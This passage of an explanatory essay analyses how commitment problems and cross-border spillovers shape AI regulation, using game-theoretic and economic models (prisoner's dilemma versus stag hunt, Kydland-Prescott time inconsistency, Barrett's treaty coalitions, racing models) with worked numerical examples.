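# Commitment problems and cross-border spillovers in AI regulation

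## The two problems and why AI regulation has both

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to limit accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over powerful systems. Two problems, both familiar to economists from older fields of policy, make this harder. First, a rule that a government announces today may look too expensive to keep when it is time to apply it. Second, because AI systems and their effects cross borders, a country that regulates strictly bears much of the cost itself while other countries share the benefit.

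Suppose a government announces that, in two years, every developer must test powerful new systems for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Firms can prepare by hiring testers and slowing their release schedules, or they can wait. Much of the spending on preparation is a sunk investment, which a firm cannot recover whatever rule follows, so a firm that doubts the rule will hold back. In the second year, a company in a rival country releases a stronger system. The government reconsiders the rule because the deadline is approaching, few firms are ready and a foreign competitor is pulling ahead.

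This government has a commitment problem with its own firms. A commitment problem, which economists also call time inconsistency, arises when a government announces a policy that it will later prefer not to carry out, and others foresee this. The officials may have been sincere when they announced the policy, and their reasons changed only as the date approached. Firms that doubt a rule will be enforced have less reason to prepare for it, and the rule is harder to enforce against an unprepared industry. A promise or threat is credible if its maker will still want to carry it out when the time comes, or will have no choice. A commitment device is an arrangement that penalizes a government for going back on its rule or prevents it from doing so. One common source of the problem is present bias, which means that a government gives extra weight to the present and so wants to delay while its successors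 act strictly.

The rival's release is an example of the other problem, a cross-border spillover. A spillover, or transboundary externality, is an effect of one country's AI activity or AI rules on another country that the first country does not take into account. It arises between governments at a single point in time. The two problems are separate, since a government could have commitment problems even if no other country existed, and could cause spillovers while keeping every promise.

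The European Union has been through something close to this sequence. Its AI Act was to apply obligations for "high-risk" systems from August 2026. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a postponement that still had to be negotiated (IAPP, *A view from Brussels*). By January, the proposal alone had slowed companies' spending on compliance, according to *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The main deadline then moved to December 2027, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) notes that talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" surrounded the European Parliament's vote in June 2026. But according to commentary from the law firm Pinsent Masons, lawmakers also delayed the obligations because they recognised that the Act could not work without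 technical standards and guidance, which were not ready. A government has good reason to change an unworkable rule, but to outsiders the change looks much the same as a failure of commitment.

Governments can also be tempted to tighten rules later. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) describes American firms that had bet heavily on the Trump administration's hands-off approach and then faced a proposed vetting system for AI models. Some in the industry wished for a return to the previous administration's rules. Firms that built their business on a promise of light regulation have as much reason to worry about reversals as firms that spent money on compliance.

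### Three kinds of spillover

The most obvious spillover is harm that crosses borders. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It notes that companies often deploy systems outside the country where they built them, so the people harmed may live under a government that had no say in the system's design. It also notes that a few models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in health care, finance and education around the world, so a fault in one model can appear in many countries at once. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, are the extreme case. Their safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall them after release, so a country that permits a risky release makes that decision for every other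 country too.

Competitive effects work through firms, investment and strategic position. If one country tightens its rules, firms may move to a laxer one or restructure their activities to escape the rules, which is called regulatory arbitrage. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, attributes most states' caution to the fear of driving innovation elsewhere. Great powers worry about who leads in AI. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on similar grounds, although leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated one (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will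 not yield to an AI slowdown*). Race dynamics arise when fear of falling behind a rival leads each side to accept more risk.

These statements show what politicians say they fear, but not that strict rules would make a country lose its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the choice between security and regulation is a false one. Still, the fear alone is enough for the spillover to affect policy.

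Benefits also cross borders. If a laboratory publishes a better way to detect deception in a model, every developer in the world can use it, and one country's use doesn't limit another's. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues draw the usual economic conclusion that each country is tempted to free-ride on safety work that others fund, so countries together invest too little. They add that a large state may still supply safety for its own reasons, for instance by setting standards that serve its interests and also protect others. They also note that some safety research advances what AI systems can do, so a government that shares it may lose part of its lead over a rival.

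All three kinds of spillover usually push governments toward weaker rules. A government that ignores harm to foreigners, fears losing firms and can use other countries' research will choose weaker rules than the joint optimum, the strictness that countries would choose if they could bind themselves and counted harm to each other. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) concludes that regulatory coordination should reach as far as the effects do, and proposes a global agency to coordinate it.

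Bengio and colleagues are more guarded. They write that without strong coordination, countries will find it harder to deal with cross-border externalities and regulatory arbitrage, and incompatible national standards may split markets or weaken safety measures. But coordination also limits national sovereignty, reduces experimentation with different rules, and leaves each country less room to fit rules to its own economy and institutions. It can require long negotiations among governments that want different things. They leave open where international coordination is needed and what form it should take. The joint optimum therefore need not be the same rules for every country.

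### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether countries can reach the joint optimum depends on what each would gain by departing from it. Game theory models such situations by listing each player's choices and the payoffs from every combination. A combination is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own choice. A game can have more than one equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart, so meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

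*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, presents a simple model of two countries developing AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting risk. The winner of the race receives a prize A and the loser a smaller prize B. If only one country accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c.

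In an invented example, A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter. If both countries show restraint, each has an even chance of winning and expects 6. A country that accelerates alone expects three quarters of 10 plus one quarter of 2, which is 8, less the harm, and its rival expects 4 less the harm. If both accelerate, the chances are even and each expects 6 less the harm. With a harm of 1, the payoffs are as follows, with country 1's listed first.

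| Harm = 1 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever country 2 does, country 1 gains by accelerating (7 instead of 6, or 5 instead of 3), and the same holds for country 2. In the only equilibrium, both accelerate and get 5, though both would prefer 6. A country that accelerates alone gains 1, but the spillover lowers its rival's payoff by 3, with 2 from the lost chance at the prize and 1 from the shared harm.

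Now let the harm be 3.

| Harm = 3 | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 restrains | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Here a country that expects its rival to show restraint does best to restrain itself, because it gets 6 instead of 5. This is a stag hunt, which some writers call a trust dilemma. The name comes from a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country that restrains itself alone gets only 1. With these payoffs, country 1 should restrain itself only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that country 2 will too.

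One game becomes the other when the harm exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), the amount a country adds to its expected prize by accelerating alone, which is 2 in this example. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, makes a similar calculation using the probability of disaster. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 10%.

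Writers disagree about which game AI competition resembles. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that it is a trust dilemma, because a race to superintelligence risks war and loss of control for the winner too. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that adding existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation. How each side ranks the outcomes matters more than the exact payoffs, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses about its own payoff table, and those rankings depend on beliefs about danger that governments may not share.

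### Binding and self-enforcing agreements

The two games call for different treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma that both sides play once, only a binding agreement works, meaning one that an outside authority enforces, as a court enforces a contract. Without enforcement, each side gains by cheating even when it is sure the other will comply. The great powers have no such authority above them, but international law can partly make up for this. Erdélyi and Goldsmith explain that precise legal obligations, with a third party to interpret and enforce them, make promises more credible because breaking a promise then has worse consequences.

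A self-enforcing agreement lasts only because each party loses more by breaking it than it gains. Mutual restraint in a stag hunt already meets this condition. The difficulty is assurance, because each government needs some way to verify that the other is holding back.

Repetition can make restraint self-enforcing in a prisoner's dilemma as well. Suppose the countries play the first table every year, and each threatens to accelerate for good after the other's first breach. A country that cheats then gains 1 this year and loses 1 in every later year. The agreement holds if the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a government puts on next year relative to this one, is at least one half. It fails if both sides know which year will be the last. Both would cheat in that year because no punishment could follow. Knowing this, they would also cheat the year before, and so on back to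 the first year. Abraham and colleagues doubt that ordinary repetition fits AI, since a decisive breakthrough might end the game at any time.

### How the two problems meet

The calculation about repetition links the two problems, because a government that gives in to present bias at home puts too little weight on the future to be a reliable partner abroad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an American example. A 2023 order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, but the requirement disappeared with a change of administration. It argues that this kind of instability weakens both domestic safety rules and international agreements.

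The tables show that a country can end up worse off if it solves its commitment problem before turning to its neighbours. Suppose country 1 uses a perfect commitment device to bind itself to restraint whatever happens. In the stag hunt, country 2 sees the promise and restrains itself too, because it prefers 6 to 5. In the prisoner's dilemma, country 2 accelerates, and country 1 gets 3 instead of the 5 it would otherwise have had. A conditional promise, to restrain if and only if the other side does, would bring both countries to 6 in either game. But in the prisoner's dilemma country 1 would later gain by breaking that promise, so it is credible only if country 1 can bind itself to keep it.

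Whether solving one problem helps or hinders solving the other therefore depends in particular on whether both problems push rules in the same direction. If they do, they reinforce each other, as when a government is tempted to drop a safety rule and foreign competition adds to the temptation. If they push in opposite directions, they offset each other. For example, a government may want to tighten its rules after firms have spent billions on data centres because it promised light ones. The fear that firms will build their next data centres abroad restrains it. If the competing countries then agreed on common strict rules, that restraint would weaken, and investors would have less reason to believe any of those governments' promises.

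A commitment device strong enough to stop a government from giving in to lobbying may also stop it from correcting a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in regulating AI. AI changes faster than evidence about its risks accumulates, so early rules may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting leaves people exposed to those risks.

Different kinds of evidence can answer different questions about these two problems. Formal models show which assumptions produce which result, as when raising the harm from 1 to 3 changed the game, but they don't measure how much harm governments actually expect. In experiments, researchers can set the payoffs and vary one condition at a time, such as whether players can make binding promises, though the players are seldom heads of government and the stakes are small. Trade, climate and monetary policy provide decades of decisions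 by governments under pressure, but a tariff or an interest rate is easier to reverse than the release of an open-weight model. The record of AI regulation itself is the most direct evidence, but it covers the shortest period, and several explanations fit events such as the European delay.

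## Models of a government that cannot bind itself

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that discretion can produce a worse result than a binding rule, even when the government is competent, well informed and wants what society wants. Economists had previously seen little reason for a government to bind itself, since one with full discretion could adopt any good policy and still change course later. Fischer, in a 1988 survey of the debate over monetary rules, describes this apparent superiority of discretion as the weak point in the case for rules until 1977.

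### Kydland and Prescott's argument

The simplest version has two periods. In each period, the government chooses a policy (π₁, then π₂), and firms and households make decisions (x₁, then x₂). Society's welfare, S, depends on all four. Firms and households look ahead, so x₁ depends on both the policy already in force, π₁, and the policy they expect in the second period.

When the second period arrives, x₁ is history. A government doing its best from that point on chooses π₂ so that

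∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

This counts the policy's direct effect on welfare and its effect through what people do now. A government that could have fixed π₂ at the very start would have used a longer condition:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The added term measures how the expectation of π₂ changed people's earlier decisions and how that change affected welfare. By the second period those decisions are past, so the government drops the term, and people in the first period know that it will. The two conditions agree only if the added term is zero, which happens if the later policy has no influence on early decisions or if the change in those decisions does not affect welfare.

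Kydland and Prescott call the policy that is best at each date "consistent", and the better plan "inconsistent" because the government will later want to abandon it. The problem arises even when the policymaker weighs the whole future correctly, though the present bias described earlier would make it worse. It arises because a later policymaker has no reason to care how expectations of its choices shaped decisions made before it took office. People don't have to predict policy perfectly for this to happen, as long as they have some idea of how it responds to events.

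The best-known application is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected, so a government is tempted to raise inflation unexpectedly. People anticipate this, and the country gets high inflation without lower unemployment.

### The temptation to relax a rule

Kydland and Prescott also give an example much closer to regulation. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but that once houses stand there, it is worth paying for dams and levees. The government may announce that it will never build them. Buyers expect it to change its mind once the houses are there, so they build, and the army engineers then build the dams. A law against building on the plain would have prevented both the houses and the dams.

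A hypothetical AI product illustrates the same logic. It is worth 60 to society before any harm, and 30 of that goes to the firm that makes it. Its expected harm is 40, but safety work costing the firm 10 would cut that to 5. The government says it will block any product whose maker has skipped the work.

| Firm | Government | Society gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the safety work | Allows release | 45 | 20 |
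| Skips it | Allows release | 20 | 30 |
| Skips it | Blocks release | 0 | 0 |

If the firm skips the work, the government must choose between 20 from allowing the release and 0 from blocking it, so it allows the release. The firm foresees this and skips the work. Society ends up with 20 instead of the 45 it would have had if the firm had believed a threat to block the release. The government would never have had to carry out that threat.

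The commitment problem arises only when the untested product's expected harm is between 15 and 60. Above 60, the government would want to block the product, so its threat would be credible without any special arrangement. Below 15, the safety work wouldn't be worth its cost. Between these values, the work is worth doing, but the government would rather allow the untested product than ban it.

The example also gives the government only two options. If the firm could still do the work at the last minute, and the delay did less than 25 of harm to society, the government would order the firm to do it. The government could also use a fine. Blocking the product destroys 20 of value, while a fine of 15 only moves money from the firm to the treasury. The firm would then earn 15 by skipping the work and 20 by doing it, so it would do it. A smaller threat can therefore work better, provided that the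 government is willing to take the money. A government that wants its AI firms to have cash for the next model may be very reluctant to do so.

### The temptation to tighten a rule

Governments can also be tempted to take more from firms after they have invested. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents. Once an invention exists, society gains most if everyone can use it freely, so the best policy then is to refuse the patent. An inventor who expects this won't invent. Their other example is from the 1970s, when some people proposed taxing away oil companies' "excessive" profits and argued, correctly, that the tax couldn't affect past decisions. But Kydland and Prescott suspected that companies were already holding back from investing in new sources of oil because they expected price controls.

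Suppose an AI system costs a firm 20 to develop and will earn 30. Once the firm has spent the 20, the government can impose a tax or a demanding new requirement that costs the firm 25. The firm will still release the system because it keeps 5 by doing so, but it loses 15 on the whole project. A firm that expects this treatment will not develop the system. A trained AI model is like a patented invention in that most of the expense comes first and wider use afterwards costs comparatively little.

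The two temptations distort different decisions. A firm that expects the government to relax its safety rules does too little safety work, and a firm that expects the government to seize its returns invests too little in its product. A firm can reasonably expect both from the same government at different times, for instance before and after a serious accident.

Kydland and Prescott note that the people who hold power may gain by limiting it. A majority of workers might rationally choose a constitution that stops them from expropriating capitalists, because people save more when their wealth is safe, and the extra capital raises wages.

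### Testing before release

Most economic models of AI regulation focus on uncertainty about harm and treat commitment as a secondary issue. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (not the Erdélyi and Goldsmith paper of the same title), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a single developer whose system may harm people other than its users. The harm grows with the number of users, but its size is unknown, and the developer is more optimistic about it than the regulator. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited group, and a larger group is more likely to reveal the risks. In the second period, the developer either offers the system to everyone or withdraws it.

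Taxes don't solve this problem. An optimistic developer who had to pay for whatever harm occurred would expect a small bill and release too readily. A tax on expected harm could correct for this optimism only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy instead. When uncertainty is high, the regulator caps the number of users in the first period. It then looks at the results and either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome.

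The threat of withdrawal is credible in this model because the best policy is derived "without commitment". The regulator chooses its second-period policy only after seeing the test results, and it orders withdrawal exactly when expected harm exceeds expected benefit. It prefers withdrawal at that point, so the threat does not depend on an earlier promise.

The model avoids the commitment problem because its developer has no way to spend money on making the system safer. The developer's only early decision is how many people to test on. Developers always want a larger test than the regulator does, so the cap determines the test's size whatever they expect to happen later, and Kydland and Prescott's added term is therefore zero. If the developer could spend money on safety, the problem would return. The untested product in the example above brings society 60 and does 40 of harm, so a regulator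 following the rule that makes withdrawal credible would approve it even though the firm was unprepared.

The model also assumes that withdrawing a system causes no disruption or political trouble. Customers haven't built their work around it, and no minister has to justify the withdrawal. Taking a system away from a few thousand testers is surely easier than taking it from millions of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues could have used this as another argument for small tests, though they don't need it. If the developer can't reverse a release at all, as with open-weight models, testing has no purpose in their model and the regulator makes only one decision, at the start.

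They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a sign that developers will limit a release to learn about its risks. The example supports that part of their model, but a company's voluntary limit is weak evidence about what happens when a regulator orders a withdrawal that the company opposes.

### Adoption that firms cannot undo

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, at a date nobody can predict. If it does, some of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. As time passes without a disaster, society grows more confident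 that none is coming.

A sector should adopt the new technology once the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the rate at which society currently expects a disaster to arrive, multiplied by the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology and by the damage if it does. Sectors should therefore adopt in order from safest to most dangerous. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen, an expected wait of 20 years if it does, and a 50% chance of getting stuck. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a technology that improves faster also does more damage in a disaster. They stress that the true values are very uncertain, so the direction of the result matters more than the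 dates.

Firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use or a regulatory sandbox can slow them down. Acemoglu and Lensman use "regulatory sandbox" to mean a policy that lets sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind beats no regulation whenever firms bear less than the full damage.

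A footnote sets aside taxes that a government would impose after a disaster, partly because these "may not be credible". By then every firm that can switch back has done so, and the tax would change nobody's behaviour. The argument for taxing the oil companies rested on the same observation. A tax on past decisions neither helps nor harms incentives, so whether a government collects it depends on whether it would rather spare the industry or have the money.

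Acemoglu and Lensman leave open whether a government would stick to the sandbox's closing date. Firms in their model can switch back and forth freely until a disaster strikes, so they can't limit the government's later choices by adopting early. In practice, adoption may become permanent before any disaster. Their own example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. A firm that expects the government to tolerate whatever people already depend on has a reason to spread its product quickly, just as buyers on the flood plain have a reason to build.

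### Weak rules that lower safety

A rule can fail even if the government fully enforces it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two firms that work on a product in turn. A generalist builds a general-purpose model and chooses how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes.

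The table applies their formulas with every cost and revenue parameter set to 1 and the revenue split equally. A floor is a minimum level of safety that the law requires.

| Legal floors | Generalist's safety level | Final safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 on the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 on the generalist, 1 on the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

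The floor of 0.49 lowers safety even though the firms were already exceeding it. The generalist knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety, and the specialist pays for everything and barely breaks even. The loss of safety is tiny here, but with these parameters a floor of 0.38 would lower the final level from 0.50 to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form and a single specialist, there is always some weak floor on the specialist alone that lowers safety, however the firms share the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

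Floors on both firms have the opposite effect. Both firms would earn more if the generalist went to 0.5 and the specialist then went to 1, but they can't arrange this by themselves. Once the generalist was at 0.5, the specialist would do best to stop at 0.75, and the generalist's profit would be about 0.13, less than it makes with no agreement. Legal floors let each firm rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation, although companies can have other motives, such as burdening smaller competitors.

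The regulator in this model announces its floors first and punishes violations strictly, so firms have no reason to doubt it. If they did doubt it, the two results would combine. Suppose a government announces a floor of 1 for specialists, but everyone expects it to settle for 0.4 later. A generalist with no floor of its own will behave as it would under a floor of 0.4 and leave the safety work to others. An ambitious rule that firms don't believe could therefore reduce safety below the level they would have provided with no rule.

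### Domestic commitment devices

A commitment device can work without being perfect. In the release example, a firm that does the safety work earns 20 for certain, while a firm that skips it earns 30 if the government gives way and nothing if it doesn't. The firm will do the work unless it thinks the government is more than two-thirds likely to give way. A rough test of the devices available to a single country is whether they keep the firm's estimate at or below two-thirds.

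A statute is the most obvious way for a government to commit itself, because a legislature needs longer to change a law than a minister needs to change guidance. Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. If every later change to an AI rule had to wait as long, a government couldn't relax the rule in time to rescue a firm that was unprepared today. But a legislature that can pass such a law can also repeal it, and EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems even though they were in a statute. AI rules are also hard to keep simple, because they may depend on technical tests that few outsiders can follow, and officials can weaken a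 test without changing the law.

An independent regulator takes the decision away from politicians. It helps if the regulator dislikes harm more than the government does. A regulator that counted each unit of harm as 1.6 would value the untested product at 60 − 64, or −4, and block it. The firm would foresee this and do the safety work, and the regulator would then approve the product. But the same regulator would also block some products that no safety work could improve but that would still benefit society on balance. It also offers no protection against the temptation to tighten, because such a regulator prefers to tighten. And politicians can usually replace its head or cut its budget.

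Liability gives the firm a reason to do the safety work whether or not anyone threatens to block the product. In the example, paying for 30% of the expected harm would be enough. But a firm can't pay more than it has, so liability is weakest against the largest harms. Suppose the expected harm of 40 is a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 400, and the firm can pay at most its revenue of 30. Its expected bill is only 3, so it skips the work. Guerreiro and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general form, and argue that limited liability strengthens the case for acting before release, for example through compulsory insurance or testing.

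Uncertainty about future liability can also discourage firms from investing. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. This fits the idea that firms invest less when a government may be tempted to tighten the law later, since patenting fell when the change was only a possibility. However, patent counts don't show whether the missing implants would have been good ones.

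Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that a government set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which could inspect it, impose requirements and collect fines. Companies could switch regulators, and the competition would push regulators to find cheaper and better methods. The government would audit the results and suspend or revoke the licences of regulators that fell short. It might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

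As a commitment device, this arrangement puts some distance between politicians and decisions about individual products. But the government may still be tempted to go easy on a regulator that oversees a leading AI company, because revoking the regulator's licence would disrupt that company. Clark and Hadfield warn that private regulators might help their clients to cheat, and that competition could fail if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, which may well be the case for the most powerful systems. They also foresee that, after a serious accident, legislators may be tempted to tighten the rules by pushing the private regulators aside and dictating the details themselves. Companies that expect this will have less reason to cooperate beforehand. Among the precedents they discuss, they count the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a failure and find private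 certification of medical devices more hopeful.

### The value of flexibility

All of these devices can also stop a government from correcting a mistake, which matters for AI because of the evidence dilemma described earlier. David Collingridge set out a related dilemma, now named after him, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

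This problem differs from Kydland and Prescott's, which arises even when the government knows everything, but the two make each other worse. Waiting for evidence gives firms time to make their products indispensable, and a government is most tempted to give way when a product is indispensable. Committing early avoids that, but the government may commit to the wrong rule.

The release example gives a rough sense of how much this risk matters. Suppose the safety work might turn out to be impossible, perhaps because nobody has developed the tests. A rigid ban yields 45 if the work is possible and 0 if it is not, while a government with full discretion gets 20 either way. On average, the ban is better unless the chance of impossibility exceeds five in nine, though different payoffs would change that threshold. *Optimal discretion*, a Federal Reserve working paper on monetary policy, similarly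 finds that where discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is best only under certain circumstances.

The value of flexibility also depends on how people learn about the risks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, knowledge arrives with time whether or not anyone uses the technology, so society can learn a lot by waiting and loses little. Gans assumes that people learn about the harm by using the technology and, as Guerreiro and colleagues summarise the result, finds that this can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible. Each assumption probably holds for some AI risks. Researchers can look for dangerous abilities in a laboratory, but they may learn how a chatbot affects schoolchildren only after schoolchildren have used it. The case for firm advance commitments is strongest where nobody can undo a release, because the government's discretion is of no use after the release.

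Constantly revising a policy can also do harm. In one of Kydland and Prescott's simulations, policymakers repeatedly estimated how firms responded to an investment tax credit, then set the credit at what looked like the best level. The first two rounds helped. After the third, performance got worse, and the process settled at a result clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another simulation it never settled, and the swings grew with each round. Each new policy changed how firms behaved, which made the previous estimates wrong.

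The policies that did better in these simulations still responded to events, but by a formula fixed in advance. A legislature could do the same for AI, for example by writing into law that a test becomes stricter if systems show a certain dangerous ability, or that a restriction lapses after some number of years without a serious incident. In the release example, the best arrangement is to excuse only firms that couldn't have done the safety work. It yields 45 when the work is possible and 20 when it isn't.

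Somebody then has to tell firms that couldn't comply from firms that didn't try, and the excuse has to be something firms can't bring about by waiting. A general lack of preparation fails this test, since firms could produce it together by holding back. A missing technical standard looks like a better excuse, though Clark and Hadfield point out that the committees that write such standards rely heavily on volunteers from the companies that will have to meet them.

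## Models of spillovers and racing between countries

Even if every government can bind itself perfectly, so that firms believe whatever it announces, a government may still choose weak rules. In the earlier example, the maker of an AI product could spend 10 on safety work and cut the expected harm from 40 to 5. If three quarters of that harm would fall on people abroad, the work saves the home country only 8.75, which is less than it costs. A government that considers only its own citizens won't require the work, although the world as a whole would gain 25.

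### Each country's share of the harm

The shortfall grows with the number of countries. In a model with ten identical countries, each chooses how strict its rules are. Strictness of s costs a country s²/2, and each unit prevents harm worth 1 in each of the ten countries. A country acting alone tightens its rules until the next unit costs as much as it saves at home, which happens at s = 1. If it counted the harm prevented in all ten countries, it would choose s = 10. Each country's net benefit is 9.5 when all ten act alone and 50 when all ten choose the joint optimum.

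Following Thomas Schelling's work on games with many players, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that an actor who bears only about 1/N of the harm from an act has more reason to go ahead as N grows, if the private gain and the total harm are fixed. Large countries are a partial exception. A country that would suffer 40% of the world's harm has a much stronger reason to regulate than one that would suffer 1%, as long as it isn't worried about a rival.

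### Why treaties stay small

A treaty could take all ten countries to a strictness of 10. But the treaty is a public good, because outsiders enjoy the safety it produces without having to regulate as strictly as members. Scott Barrett modeled this problem for environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, each country decides whether to join. Members then choose what is best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

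A simple version of the model, applied to the ten countries, gives these payoffs.

| Members | Each member's strictness | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | – |

If one country leaves a treaty that all ten have joined, its net benefit rises from 50 to 81.5, because its own costs fall from 50 to 0.5 while the other nine stay almost as strict as before. The remaining members relax their rules only a little, since they no longer count the harm the leaver suffers. In a coalition of three, a country that left would lose exactly as much from this relaxation as it saved, so members have no reason to leave. A fourth country won't join, because its net benefit would fall from 15.5 to 14. The limit stays at three however many countries there are,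 and with ten countries a coalition of three captures only about 12% of the gain from full cooperation. Barrett found that other costs and benefits can support larger coalitions, but only where full cooperation would gain little over countries acting separately. His model leaves out governments' present bias, which can also change the size of a stable coalition.

For AI, whether a treaty can last depends a lot on how many countries matter. If only two did, the same formulas would give each a payoff of 2 with a treaty and 1.5 without one. Neither would leave openly, because the other would relax its own rules in response. But a country that secretly went back to a strictness of 1 would get 2.5. Two powers could therefore sustain a treaty if each could see what the other was doing.

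Outsiders are again a problem if smaller countries can also build dangerous systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Most of these programmes probably couldn't afford to train a leading model today. With AI, staying out is also more tempting than the table suggests, because an outsider may attract the firms that the members regulate.

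### More teams, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models in which every player cares about coming first, unlike the players in Barrett's model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The teams could be companies or national projects, because the mathematics is the same for both. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

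A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill largely decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

The table applies their formulas for the probability of disaster to a few cases.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
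|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

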